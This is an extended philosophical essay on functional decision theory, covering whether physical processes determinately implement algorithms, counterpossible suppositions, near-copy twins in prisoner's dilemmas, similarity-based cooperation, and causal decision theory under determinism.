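To work out what would have changed if her function had returned a different answer, an agent needs to know which physical processes compute that function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is no fact about this, because whether two processes run the same algorithm depends on how somebody chooses to interpret them. If he is right, functional decision theory (FDT) gives no definite advice even when a predictor simulates the agent in full.

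### The sign-reversing calculator

MacAskill imagines two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign country and is identical except that it reverses the sign of every answer, so it displays −7336 where ours displays 7336. We can describe the foreign machine in two ways:

- The minus sign on its display means what ours means. The machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so it runs a different algorithm from ours.
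- In its home country, a minus sign on a display marks a positive number, and a number without one is negative. The two machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

Opening up the machine wouldn't help, because both descriptions fit every circuit in it. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to predictors:

1. FDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and two-boxing if the predictor's success is a mere correlation.
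2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing in the process makes one interpretation correct, so the choice between them is arbitrary.
4. There is therefore no fact about whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and no fact about what FDT recommends.

He expects the same trouble for any account of when two algorithms are similar, or of when one process subjunctively depends on another.

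A defender could reject the third step by supplying a theory of which algorithms a process runs. MacAskill warns that on most such theories, a process runs far too many. They require only a mapping from physical states to the steps of an algorithm, and there are usually many such mappings. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of them. The agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined her function returning a different answer.

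This could lead her to choose badly. Suppose a rise in share prices tomorrow would be worth $10,000,000 to her, and some mapping treats a rise as the output "two-box" and a fall as the output "one-box". She would value two-boxing at $10,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. She would therefore take both boxes and get $1,000, and her choice would have no effect on share prices. Demski, replying for FDT, agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence, and he calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

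### A program in a rock

The mathematical theory of computation deals with abstract machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, how they relate to physical ones is a separate question. Philosophers call this relation implementation, and their debate over it includes a well-known earlier version of MacAskill's worry about the economy.

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, which is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B:

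1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and divide the time into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Each interval therefore has its own set of physical states. Call these sets s1 to s7.
3. Let A stand for s1, s3, s5 and s7, and let B stand for s2, s4 and s6.
4. Under this mapping, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine would.

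The same method works for any machine that takes no input. Shagrir compares Putnam's claim with one by John Searle, who said that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If mappings are this easy to construct, an FDT agent who counted every implementation of her reasoning would have to count rocks and walls.

### What the counterfactual test excludes

Chalmers replies that a mapping must hold both for the states a system was in and for those it might have been in. Whenever the rock is in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that maps to B. Putnam's rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping doesn't include. Putnam's mapping covers only a single run, which isn't enough to show that the rock runs the algorithm.

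A clock passes the test, because it goes reliably from one minute to the next, and we can map odd minutes to state A and even minutes to state B. If a machine has other states that never come up in the run, the system also needs a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers shows that anything containing a clock and a dial implements every machine that takes no inputs. He concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind.

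The two-state machine can also take an input. It changes state on input 1 and stays in the same state on input 0. The table compares a clock with a strip of paper on which a pen records each input. The strip maps to A if it contains an even number of 1s and to B if the number is odd.

| State now | Input | State the rule requires | State of the clock | State of the paper strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
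| A | 0 | A | B | A |
| A | 1 | B | B | B |
| B | 0 | B | A | B |
| B | 1 | A | A | A |

The clock fails because its behavior doesn't depend on the input. The strip gets every row right and would do so for any inputs, so it satisfies Chalmers's requirement. But the strip only stores a list, and the person reading it has to do the counting.

Chalmers accepts that this is a general problem. A system with a dial and a full record of its inputs implements every finite-state automaton whose outputs it reproduces. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 whatever the result. If we attach a dial and an input record to the simple device, it counts as implementing the complicated one.

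### Restricting the mappings

To remedy this, Chalmers describes machines as having many parts, each located in its own region of space. A mapping must then hold part by part, for every combination of values the parts could take. To fake this with records, every part would have to store the contents of all the others. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. No real object could do this for long, though Chalmers would still like a definition that excluded it in principle.

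Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, argues that small, ordinary objects can still qualify as implementing a computation. Suppose a weighing scale can hold weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grams, each in its own spot. The pointer's position shows which weights are present. If we label the positions for 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on "prime" and the others "not prime", the scale appears to test binary numbers for primality. We can also let the absence of the 1-gram and 16-gram weights stand for 1 and relabel the pointer to match, so that an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

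Mallah blames the mapping, which does the work that the scale is supposed to do, and proposes two rules to prevent this:

- Someone who knows the physical state behind a part's current value must not be able to work out the earlier values that produced it, unless the current value alone reveals them.
- Nor must that physical state reveal the current values of the other parts.

The scale breaks the first rule because the pointer's position reveals every weight, while the label "prime" does not. The paper strip also breaks it because it keeps the whole history of inputs. A push-button lamp can implement the two-state machine properly if it keeps no trace of whether someone just switched it on or it was already on.

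These restrictions weaken the objection about the economy. To satisfy them, a part of the economy would need the right internal organisation, not just a lucky series of share prices. It would also have to be working on the agent's own problem, because FDT's nodes include the input. If a bank did set its prices by running the agent's decision program on the problem in front of her, she would have good reason to take the bank into account.

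Philosophers have not agreed on a final set of restrictions. Kersten (2026), reviewing a 2024 book on the subject in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, still finds it surprisingly hard to justify the intuitive view that a laptop computes and a bucket of water does not.

None of these restrictions settles the case of the two calculators. A simple electronic gate has the same ambiguity. Its output voltage is high if both input voltages are high, and low otherwise:

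| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means "true" | If low means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | True | False |
| One high, one low | Low | False | True |
| Both low | Low | False | True |

Suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high means "true", the gate computes "and". If low means "true", it computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Both mappings hold for every possible input, and neither performs part of the computation itself. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes.

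Chalmers and Mallah can accept this. In Mallah's analogy, one person may call an object round and another may call it rubber, and both descriptions are true whoever is looking. Likewise, a process can implement several algorithms at once, and it is still a matter of fact whether it implements a given one under a given mapping. MacAskill therefore has good grounds to deny that a process has one true algorithm, but his conclusion about FDT's advice needs the further assumption that the advice changes with the description.

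### Whether relabelling changes the advice

One reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the two calculators are isomorphic, so we needn't ask whether their algorithms are really the same. If a French-speaking simulation of the agent answers "deux boîtes" whenever the agent answers "two boxes", the agent can compare the consequences of each pair of answers and ignore differences in weight, speed and power consumption, which don't affect what is in box B.

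Suppose a simulator raises a lever if the simulated agent takes one box, and the raised lever fills box B. Someone could read a raised lever as "two-box" and say that the simulator computes the opposite of the agent's function. But that reading doesn't change how the lever affects the box. If her function returns "one-box", the lever still rises and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "two-box", the lever stays down and she gets $1,000. She should take one box on either reading. FDT counts the simulator as long as the lever would have moved differently if her function had returned a different answer, even if the simulator doesn't compute the same function.

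A physical reversal is different from a change of interpretation. Suppose an agent plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against a copy whose builder may have crossed two wires. If the wires are crossed, the copy defects when its program returns "cooperate" and cooperates when its program returns "defect". The agent should cooperate if the probability that the wires are straight is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for any other imperfect match. If she knows that the wires are crossed, she should defect, because the copy will then cooperate and she will get $1,001,000. She is uncertain about how the wires run, and she can't remove that uncertainty by adopting a different interpretation.

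Some defenders of FDT say that the calculators share a subfunction, since the foreign machine has to work out the ordinary sum before it can reverse the sign. A critic asks why we shouldn't instead say that our own calculator works out the negative answer and then drops the minus sign. In mathematics, a function is just a set of input-output pairs, and neither of these two sets comes before the other. FDT works with either description, because an observer will imagine the same changes to the two displays whether she imagines a different sum or a different negative of the sum.

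Another reply is that two processes are linked if knowing the output of one would help someone work out the output of the other. With simple sums this help is hard to notice, because anyone can do the calculation without looking at either machine. But an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what her own function will return, so learning its output could help her work out what her copies will do. This criterion alone would also count the gene test as linked to her choice, since she might guess the test's result from what she chooses, so the reply has to specify a particular kind of inference.

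A proof can link an agent's program to her twin's, even if the twin's programming language swaps capital and small letters. The agent needs a rule for translating one language into the other, but she doesn't have to decide what a capital letter "really" means. Because the proof is only about programs, she must also know that the machine in the other room runs the translated program. If Putnam were right, a rock would also count as running it.

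A rock would be no use to her, however. Petroncini points out that the mapping from a processor's voltages to 0s and 1s is fixed before the processor runs any program, whereas nobody can write down Putnam's mapping without already knowing how the computation goes. Like the plaque, the rock matches whichever answer she gives only if someone changes the labels to suit it, but the simulator's lever moves to match her answer while the labels stay the same.

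This supports the view in pragmatic FDT that only exploitable matches should affect a choice. It also answers MacAskill's example of the economy, as long as the agent fixes the labels before she compares her options. Share prices that don't depend on her decision can then match at most one of the answers she might give.

Chalmers's test for whether a physical system implements a computation depends on what the system would do if it started in another state or received another input, both of which are possible. But FDT requires us to suppose that the agent's function returns a different output for the same input, which is impossible. Someone could therefore settle every question about implementation and still not know how to imagine that impossible case.

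Demski questions whether MacAskill can accept the consequences of denying that there are facts about computation. On a computational view of the mind, whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations are running in it, not on what it is made of. If there are no facts about which computations are running, that view must be false. This makes MacAskill's claim harder to accept but doesn't refute it, because he could reject the computational view.

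### Links that exist in the agent's knowledge

Demski also suggests treating FDT's suppositions as subjective, as many people treat probabilities. Two people with different information can reasonably disagree about the chance of rain, and they might also disagree about what depends on a decision. Demski admits that this extra freedom is still a drawback.

In one example, a reliable predictor tells an agent that a card in a sealed box shows the answer she is about to give. The card reads either "yes" or "no", and she doesn't know which. As far as she can tell, her answer will match the card, although the card computes nothing. The same card could also match the answer of someone considering an entirely different question.

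A defender of the subjective view replies that the predictor probably simulated the agent and then chose a box to match. In that case, her decision function influenced the choice, and a different answer would have led to a different box. If nobody chose the box and the match is pure luck, the agent is wrong to believe that her answer and the box are linked.

An example involving an asteroid is harder for the defender. Suppose a predictor she has good reason to trust tells her that the asteroid will miss the Earth if her next movement is to turn her head left, and hit it if she turns right. She knows nothing else about the asteroid's orbit. If she goes by what she can infer from each movement, she should turn left to save the Earth.

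The predictor probably worked out which way she would turn, looked up the asteroid's orbit, and announced whichever correspondence fitted. If she had been going to turn the other way, the predictor would have announced the opposite correspondence and the asteroid would have followed the same path, just as relabeling the rock's states would not have changed the rock.

But she has already heard the announcement. If she holds it fixed, her choice is evidence about the orbit. If she lets it vary, she must imagine that the predictor announced something else. She can infer from her information that the movement and the orbit are correlated, but not whether to hold the announcement fixed. Treating links as subjective therefore removes the need for one true interpretation of the asteroid, but it doesn't determine her choice.

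### Finding the agent in a world made of cells

Even with fixed labels, an agent has to find the places where her program runs. In a written program like Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, we can see each call to agent(). To ask what would happen if it returned 2, we could replace every call with 2 and run the result. As Nesov's example of a differently written predictor shows, this method misses some copies. We might try to catch them by allowing ourselves to rewrite the world as any provably equivalent program before making the replacement, but this allows too much:

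```
def world():
    return 5

def padded_world():
    return 5 + 1000000 * (agent() - 1)
```

Suppose agent() provably returns 1. The added term is then zero, so both programs provably return 5. If we replace agent() with 2, the padded version returns 1,000,005. We could get any payoff by changing the multiplier, even though the agent plays no part in the original world. One critic notes that this method is equivalent to asking what provably follows from "agent() returns 2", so it has the same problem that produces spurious proofs, which comes from conditionals whose "if" part is false.

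A more careful version replaces only parts of the original program that are provably equivalent to agent(). World() contains no call to pad out, so its payoff stays at 5. But this version assumes that the world is already divided into parts.

Suppose instead that the world is a grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Such a grid can contain working computers, and one of them might run agent(). The rule for the cells doesn't include agent(), so someone has to decide what counts as a subprogram. A subprogram could be a fixed block of cells, a pattern that moves across the grid, or a scattered collection of cells that exchange signals. A definition in terms of cells would also have to pick out the subprograms of the programs those computers run. The critic raised this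 problem for the replacement method, but the method's defender pointed out that FDT faces it too, because a predictor might compute the agent's function inside such a grid.

Chalmers discusses a smaller problem of this kind. A computer with virtual memory moves stored values to wherever there is room, so no fixed region corresponds to a given value. He suggests a two-stage description, in which the hardware implements a complicated machine and a purely mathematical relation connects that machine to a simpler one. Mallah similarly holds that if a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements another, the system implements both. The cells could thus implement a processor, which could implement agent(). Mallah also lets the rules that connect the components define their layout, so a tangle of wires can count as a grid if it behaves like one.

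These proposals could help an agent establish that her program is running somewhere in the grid. To use that knowledge in a decision, she also needs to know which cells to change when she supposes that agent() returned 2. If she changes only the cells that display the answer, they will no longer follow from the cells before them. If she also changes earlier cells, she can choose from many patterns, which may have different effects on the rest of the grid. The definitions of implementation don't specify which pattern to use.

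## Near-copies and suppositions that are logically impossible

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) has to use counterpossibles to compare her options. Her decision function can return only one answer for a given input, so supposing that it returned another is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

This causes few problems when the only other process is an exact copy of the agent, because the copy's answer changes with hers. A near-copy computes a slightly different function, so its answer is a separate mathematical fact. The agent has to decide whether that fact would also have been different if her own answer had been.

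Arithmetic shows why this is hard. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. A second calculator doing the same sum would presumably display 7337. But taking one from a number in a sum lowers the total by one, so 6287 + 1048 should then be 7336 instead of 7335. Repeating this step eventually gives 0 + 1048 = 1049. To avoid that result, we would have to suspend the rule at some step, and we would have no arithmetical reason to pick one step over another.

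A critic writing in 2026 asks whether one member of a pair would have returned a different answer if the other had. His pairs are a person and his brother, a person and an almost exact copy, and two successive versions of a language model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. He thinks that nothing could settle the question. Since a predictor rarely runs an exact copy of anyone, he concludes that FDT gives no clear advice even in Newcomb's problem.

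### What follows from an impossibility

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his comments. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he says that we have no good models for supposing something impossible and gives three reasons for concern.

Mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions, but their method would not work for FDT. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an FDT agent whose function actually returns "one-box" reasoned like this, she would conclude that if it returned "two-box", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

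Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge the problem but think that some impossible suppositions still make sense. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which means roughly that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and that description would still seem right after someone proved that the two are not equal.

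Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities may be incoherent. While she supposes that her function returned "two-box", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms may imply that it returns "one-box". She would then be certain of the axioms and certain that something they imply is false, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility theory from constraints on preferences, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

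He also points out that a supposition about a function isn't confined to one time and place. Suppose FDT recommends one act in a prisoner's dilemma and another in an unrelated negotiation. When an agent imagines FDT recommending a different act in the dilemma, may she hold its recommendation in the negotiation fixed? If not, she might turn down a good option today because of what she imagines FDT recommending in a different problem. This is like the question about near-copies, except that both recommendations come from the same function.

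Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only enough of this ability to judge how a particular forecast would change if her answer did. People do this fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent's hypothetical scenarios are tools for making decisions, like notes on scratch paper, and don't have to describe real possibilities.

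The comparison with mathematicians shows that people can reason from suppositions that turn out to be impossible, but not that such reasoning has a correct answer when the supposition concerns a near-copy. Mathematicians who disagree about what the conjecture implies can look for a proof, but it is unclear what FDT agents could look for if they disagree about whether a brother's choice would have changed.

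### A twin with one extra step

Suppose an agent plays the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against a twin whose program is the same as hers except for one extra line. In the simplest version, the line adds zero to a running total. In the second, it reverses the twin's final answer. In the third, it reverses the twin's answer to one problem in a thousand, and the agent can't tell whether it does so for the problem she faces.

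| What the extra line does | If only identical code counts | If only provably equal answers count | If similar code counts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds zero to a total | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Reverses every answer | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Reverses one answer in a thousand | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The last column assumes that the rest of the twin's program gives the same answer as hers, whatever that answer is. If the line adds zero, the case is the same as with an exact copy, and if it reverses every answer, the same as with the copy whose wires are crossed. If it reverses one answer in a thousand, cooperating is worth $999,000 on average and defecting is worth $2,000.

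An agent that requires identical code makes the wrong decision about the line that adds zero, as CliqueBot did with the extra comment. An agent that requires a proof handles that line correctly but gives up a great deal of money over a one-in-a-thousand exception. Only a measure of code similarity handles the exception, but it can't distinguish a harmless line from one that reverses everything, because each changes the program by the same amount. The agent would do better to measure how similar the answers are, though even an exact match may be a coincidence, as with the plaque that always reads "one-box".

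FDT's definition easily handles the line that adds zero, because the two programs still compute the same function. The difficulty begins when the functions differ on some inputs. We can picture a function as a table that lists the answer for each possible input. The agent's table and her near-copy's might have the same answers for prisoner's dilemmas but different answers for chess.

If a node stands for the whole table, the disagreement about chess gives the two agents separate nodes, and they have no reason to cooperate. If it stands for a single row, they share a node for the prisoner's dilemma, but they also share it with any program that happens to give the same answer in that row. To find a standard less strict than the first and less loose than the second, we need to know how each process arrives at its answer.

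One defender of FDT similarly suggests distinguishing a person from the small calculation she relies on in a simple game. Two people who recognise that they are in a stag hunt may both do the same calculation and hunt the stag, and that shared calculation determines what both of them do. If they had to draw matching pictures instead, they would probably fail, because a drawing depends on tastes and memories they don't share. On this view, two brothers might make one decision about a stag hunt but separate decisions about a drawing.

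This plausibly answers the question about brothers, but only where both brothers reduce the problem to the same calculation. Another participant in these discussions imagines a machine that copies a person but leaves out a random 0.001% of the neurons. He asks how the original could work out, even in principle, the probability that the copy will choose as she does. The missing neurons might make no difference, or their absence might change the one consideration that determines the copy's choice.

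### Two approximations of one theory

Even two people who both try to follow FDT are likely to be near-copies. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no real agent can carry out the ideal theory. An agent has to take shortcuts, such as estimating an expected value from a random sample, and agents with different amounts of computing power will take different ones. Each therefore runs its own approximation. If we call the two agents Ann and Ben, the graph looks like this:

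```
               ┌──> Ann's approximation ───> Ann's act
Ideal theory ──┤
               └──> Ben's approximation ───> Ben's act
```

Ann intervenes on the output of her own approximation. No arrow leads from that output to Ben's choice, so his choice stays the same and she gains $1,000 by defecting. Ben reasons in the same way, so both defect and end up with $1,000 each, even though both are committed to FDT. Soares and Levinstein had said that an agent would cooperate with a twin who runs a close approximation of her algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation of why an approximation should be enough.

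Ann would reach a different conclusion if she used conditional probabilities. Suppose each agent does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and Ann thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either option. The agents match if both follow the recommendation or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cooperating then has an expected value of $820,000, and defecting $181,000. This advantage disappears if Ann learns what the theory recommends, because Ben is then 90% likely to follow it whatever she does. Kollin therefore claims only that the evidential version of the theory cooperates when the agents are similar enough and nothing they know removes the correlation.

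Unlike Ben's decision, the forecast of a predictor who approximates Ann herself is downstream of Ann's own node, so she can one-box even if the predictor's model of her is imperfect. Ben's approximation resembles Ann's only because both approximate the same ideal, not because his is a model of hers.

Kollin considers several ways to rescue cooperation without conditional probabilities. One is for Ann to allow for some chance that she and Ben happen to use exactly the same approximation. Kollin replies that there are probably infinitely many approximations, so the chance is too small to matter. But whether it is too small depends on the payoffs. In this game Ann needs a chance of only one in a thousand, and it might be that high if she and Ben had bought the same software.

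Alternatively, both agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including this one, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin answers that their lists of simple problems would have to be identical, because each node stands for a complete set of recommendations. An FDT agent needn't accept this whole-table standard. Yudkowsky's original nodes stood for single computations with fixed inputs. If Ann and Ben both work out the ideal answer to the same prisoner's dilemma, they can share a node for it even if they treat chess differently. One reader of the essay similarly objects that logical nodes are practical modelling tools, and that different agents may draw them differently.

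Ann could also pretend to be choosing for the ideal theory itself, since Ben's approximation does depend on it. But Ben is pretending too. Kollin argues that an ideal agent who met someone pretending to be ideal would expect the pretender to cooperate, and would take advantage by defecting. Both agents follow this reasoning and defect.

The argument gives someone who wants agents to cooperate with similar opponents a reason to prefer conditional probabilities. It doesn't show that conditional probabilities give the correct theory of choice, and Kollin doesn't claim that they do. Kollin accepts that even the evidential version may fail if two agents begin with different principles and develop separately, because their choices may not be correlated enough.

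### Similarity as a number

Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the agent's choice settles what the opponent is copying or reversing, her options are worth:

- cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
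- defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She should cooperate here, and in any case where the probability of a match is above 75%. The calculation is easy because the description of the opponent refers directly to her choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask what would happen to algorithms that correlate with hers but don't refer to it, and they aren't sure that a satisfactory general answer exists.

Game theorists can avoid the question by letting the players observe how similar they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study games in which each player adopts a policy, sees a single number that measures how much the two policies differ, and then acts. They prove that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as giving the players full access to each other's source code.

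Both players might adopt a policy of cooperating if the difference between their policies is small and defecting if it is large. Two such policies are alike, so both players cooperate. If one player switches to always defecting, the difference grows and the other player defects as well. Players who tolerate small differences can keep cooperating after a small change to one program, whereas two CliqueBots would stop. As in program games, a causal decision theorist can accept this result.

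*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) presents a graded theory for symmetric games, based on how large language models reason about opponents like themselves. It defines a "*b*-similarity equilibrium", where *b* measures similarity from 0 to 1. When *b* is 0, these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. As *b* approaches 1, they come close to the best result the players could achieve by all using the same strategy. Full cooperation is the only equilibrium in one of the paper's games once *b* is above 1/2, and in another once *b* is above 2/3.

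One natural reading of *b* is the chance that a change in one player's strategy comes with the same change in the other's. In Soares and Fallenstein's game, a player who considers leaving mutual defection would then compare 2 × *b* for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/2. This agrees with the 75% threshold, because an opponent with no link to her still matches one of her two options.

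Perfect similarity between two language models would require the same underlying model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and the same instructions. For successive versions of a model, the useful results are therefore those for values of *b* slightly below 1. But the theory takes *b* as given. Even if two versions agreed on 90% of test questions, an FDT agent would still need to know how many of those shared answers would have changed in one version if they had changed in the other.

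### Replacing the function instead of its output

An agent might try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. Schwarz similarly suggests that the agent could suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is possible, since some agents do choose A.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of this kind, which they call FDT′. The agent works out how well she would do with each of a list of other functions, then copies the best one. They argue that the original problem comes back in Newcomb's case, because the predictor studied the agent's actual function, *d*. If she imagines using a one-boxing function while the forecast about *d* stays the same, the contents of box B don't change. To make the forecast change, she has to imagine every predictor of *d* forecasting as if *d* behaved like the new function. That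 again requires her to suppose that *d* returned an output it doesn't return.

Their reply is weaker if the predictor scanned the agent last week, because if she had run a different function then, the forecast would have changed through ordinary causation. But she can't infer anything about a twin on the other side of the universe by supposing that she had always been a cooperator, unless she already has a reason to suppose that the twin was different too.

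Leong, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, accepts that both must change. We find a function *f*′ that is similar to *f* but really does return a different answer, and put it in place of *f* in every linked process, rather than imagining that *f* itself returned that answer. Each world we consider is then consistent. An agent who knows too much about herself must first set some of that knowledge aside. For example, if she can take $5 or $10 and knows that she always maximises her winnings, only taking $10 is consistent with what she knows. If she forgets that she always maximises, she can compare agents who take $5 with agents who take $10, and no spurious proof can mislead her.

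Leong doesn't specify how similar *f*′ must be to *f*, or give a rule for finding the linked processes. He thinks the links depend partly on what an agent knows. Suppose a predictor can get two people to choose A by telling one of them "the other person will choose A" and the other "the other person will choose the same as you". Both statements are true, but only the second gives its hearer a reason to think of the choices as linked. Leong's method therefore gives an answer for a near-copy once the agent has decided whether to replace the near-copy's function along with her own.

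Another proposal lets an agent's source code depend on its policy. Suppose a robot learns its source code, does X, and later confirms that a program with that code always does X in its situation. If the robot asks what would have happened had it done Y, it should imagine that its programmers had written different code. That way, it doesn't have to suppose that its actual code did Y, which is logically impossible.

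This proposal gives sensible results for twins with a common origin. If one team wrote a single program for both robots, writing a different program would have changed both. If aliens wrote the twin's program independently, there is no obvious reason to imagine them writing a different one too. So the proposal would support cooperation with fewer twins than FDT does.

The proposal may also lead the robot to imagine worlds that are too different from its own. Suppose the robot has learned over many trials that turning left pays $10 and turning right pays $5. A critic points out that the most likely world in which its program turns right anyway might be one where turning right often pays $100. The robot would then turn right because of a reward that isn't there. The proposer replies that it would be stranger to imagine a program that maximises money and still prefers $5, but admits that the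 theory is unfinished.

The same author describes a more radical alternative, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before acting, she is uncertain what she will do. Like Slepnev's agent, she picks the option with the best provable result. A near-copy therefore counts only if she can prove that it matches her, and spurious proofs become a danger again. The approach also makes it hard to judge other people's choices. An observer who already knows that an agent defected can truly say both that she got a million dollars if she cooperated and that she got nothing if she cooperated.

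### Causal decision theory in a deterministic world

Defenders of FDT often reply that causal decision theory (CDT) has the same trouble. Leong describes a person who is going to defect and asks what would happen if he cooperated. Under CDT, Leong says, we suppose that he is the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, when he "magically" cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that causal decision theorists imagine the agent acting differently while its decision function behaves as before.

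Schwarz rejects this description. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine her decision function recommending one box, not recommending two while she somehow takes one. He adds that the versions of CDT developed by David Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't involve impossible suppositions, and that Judea Pearl's probably doesn't either.

The charge has more force if the world is deterministic, so that the past and the laws of nature settle everything an agent will do. It is then contradictory to suppose that she acts differently while the past and the laws both stay exactly as they are. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that causal decision theorists usually follow Lewis. They imagine the past staying the same until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws, called a miracle, makes her act differently.

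Arif Ahmed designed bets to argue against CDT when it relies on Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Let L be the statement that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose an agent is almost sure that L is true. She must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and one that pays $1 if L is false. She should bet on L. Suppose she does and wins. On Lewis's account, if she had taken the other bet, a miracle would have occurred, L would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. CDT therefore permits her to bet against L even though she is almost sure it is true.

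Ahmed's other case is closer to Newcomb's problem. H is a statement about the distant past. If H is true, the laws determine that the agent takes Bet 1, and if H is false, they determine that she takes Bet 2.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |

If she treats the past as fixed, Bet 2 is $9 better whether H is true or false, so CDT recommends it. Yet she is almost certain that she will win $1 if she takes Bet 1 and lose $1 if she takes Bet 2. The philosopher Adam Elga points out that the argument for Bet 2 has the same form as the argument for two-boxing, which gives causal decision theorists a reason to accept it. McNamara thinks that taking Bet 2 is absurd and that the case differs from Newcomb's problem.

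McNamara proposes that what we hold fixed depends on the question we are considering. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads when the coin is already in the air, and it lands heads. We naturally say that she would have won if she had accepted. We hold the result of the toss fixed because her decision had no effect on it. When the question is whether L is true, we should likewise consider only alternatives that agree with the actual world about L, and betting against L then loses. McNamara argues that a version of CDT based on this idea gives the right advice in both of Ahmed's cases.

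These cases show that CDT also needs a rule for what to hold fixed, and that Lewis's rule sometimes goes wrong. But Schwarz is right that CDT's suppositions differ in kind from FDT's. A world with a small miracle or a slightly different past is logically consistent, though it isn't ours, whereas a world in which a function returns an output it can't return is inconsistent.

FDT can't simply use Lewis's miracle, because FDT requires both an agent and her twin to change. If a tiny event in the agent's brain made her cooperate, nothing would have happened in her twin's brain, and the twin would still defect. The miracle keeps the world consistent by changing one agent and leaving everything beyond her influence as it was.

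### The duplicate who defects

The critic who asked about brothers also offers a paradox. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her at every moment before the game. In fact, the duplicate defects. The critic reasons roughly as follows:

1. The duplicate defects, so the agent should defect too.
2. If she defects, the two of them are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate.
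3. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect.

The advice seems to change every time she follows it. She doesn't know what the duplicate does, so she can't base her choice on his. The critic wants to know what she has most reason to do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know.

The reasoning fails because steps 2 and 3 both infer whether the two agents share an algorithm from the act she is considering. Two agents can defect for unrelated reasons, just as a plaque can match a player, so matching acts don't establish a link. If the agents do share an algorithm, imagining that she cooperates means imagining that the algorithm returned "cooperate", so the duplicate would have cooperated too. She has to settle whether they are linked first, then hold that fixed while she compares her options.

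| | She cooperates | She defects | FDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are linked | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Cooperate |
| They are not linked | $0 | $1,000 | Defect |

Each row gives one stable recommendation. If the agent and her duplicate are linked, the duplicate's defection means that the shared algorithm returns "defect", so the agent will defect too. Both will then have ignored FDT's advice, which is a mistake but involves no contradiction. If a chance event in one brain made them diverge just before the choice, they are not linked. The duplicate's defection is then a fact about the agent's situation, and the agent should defect.

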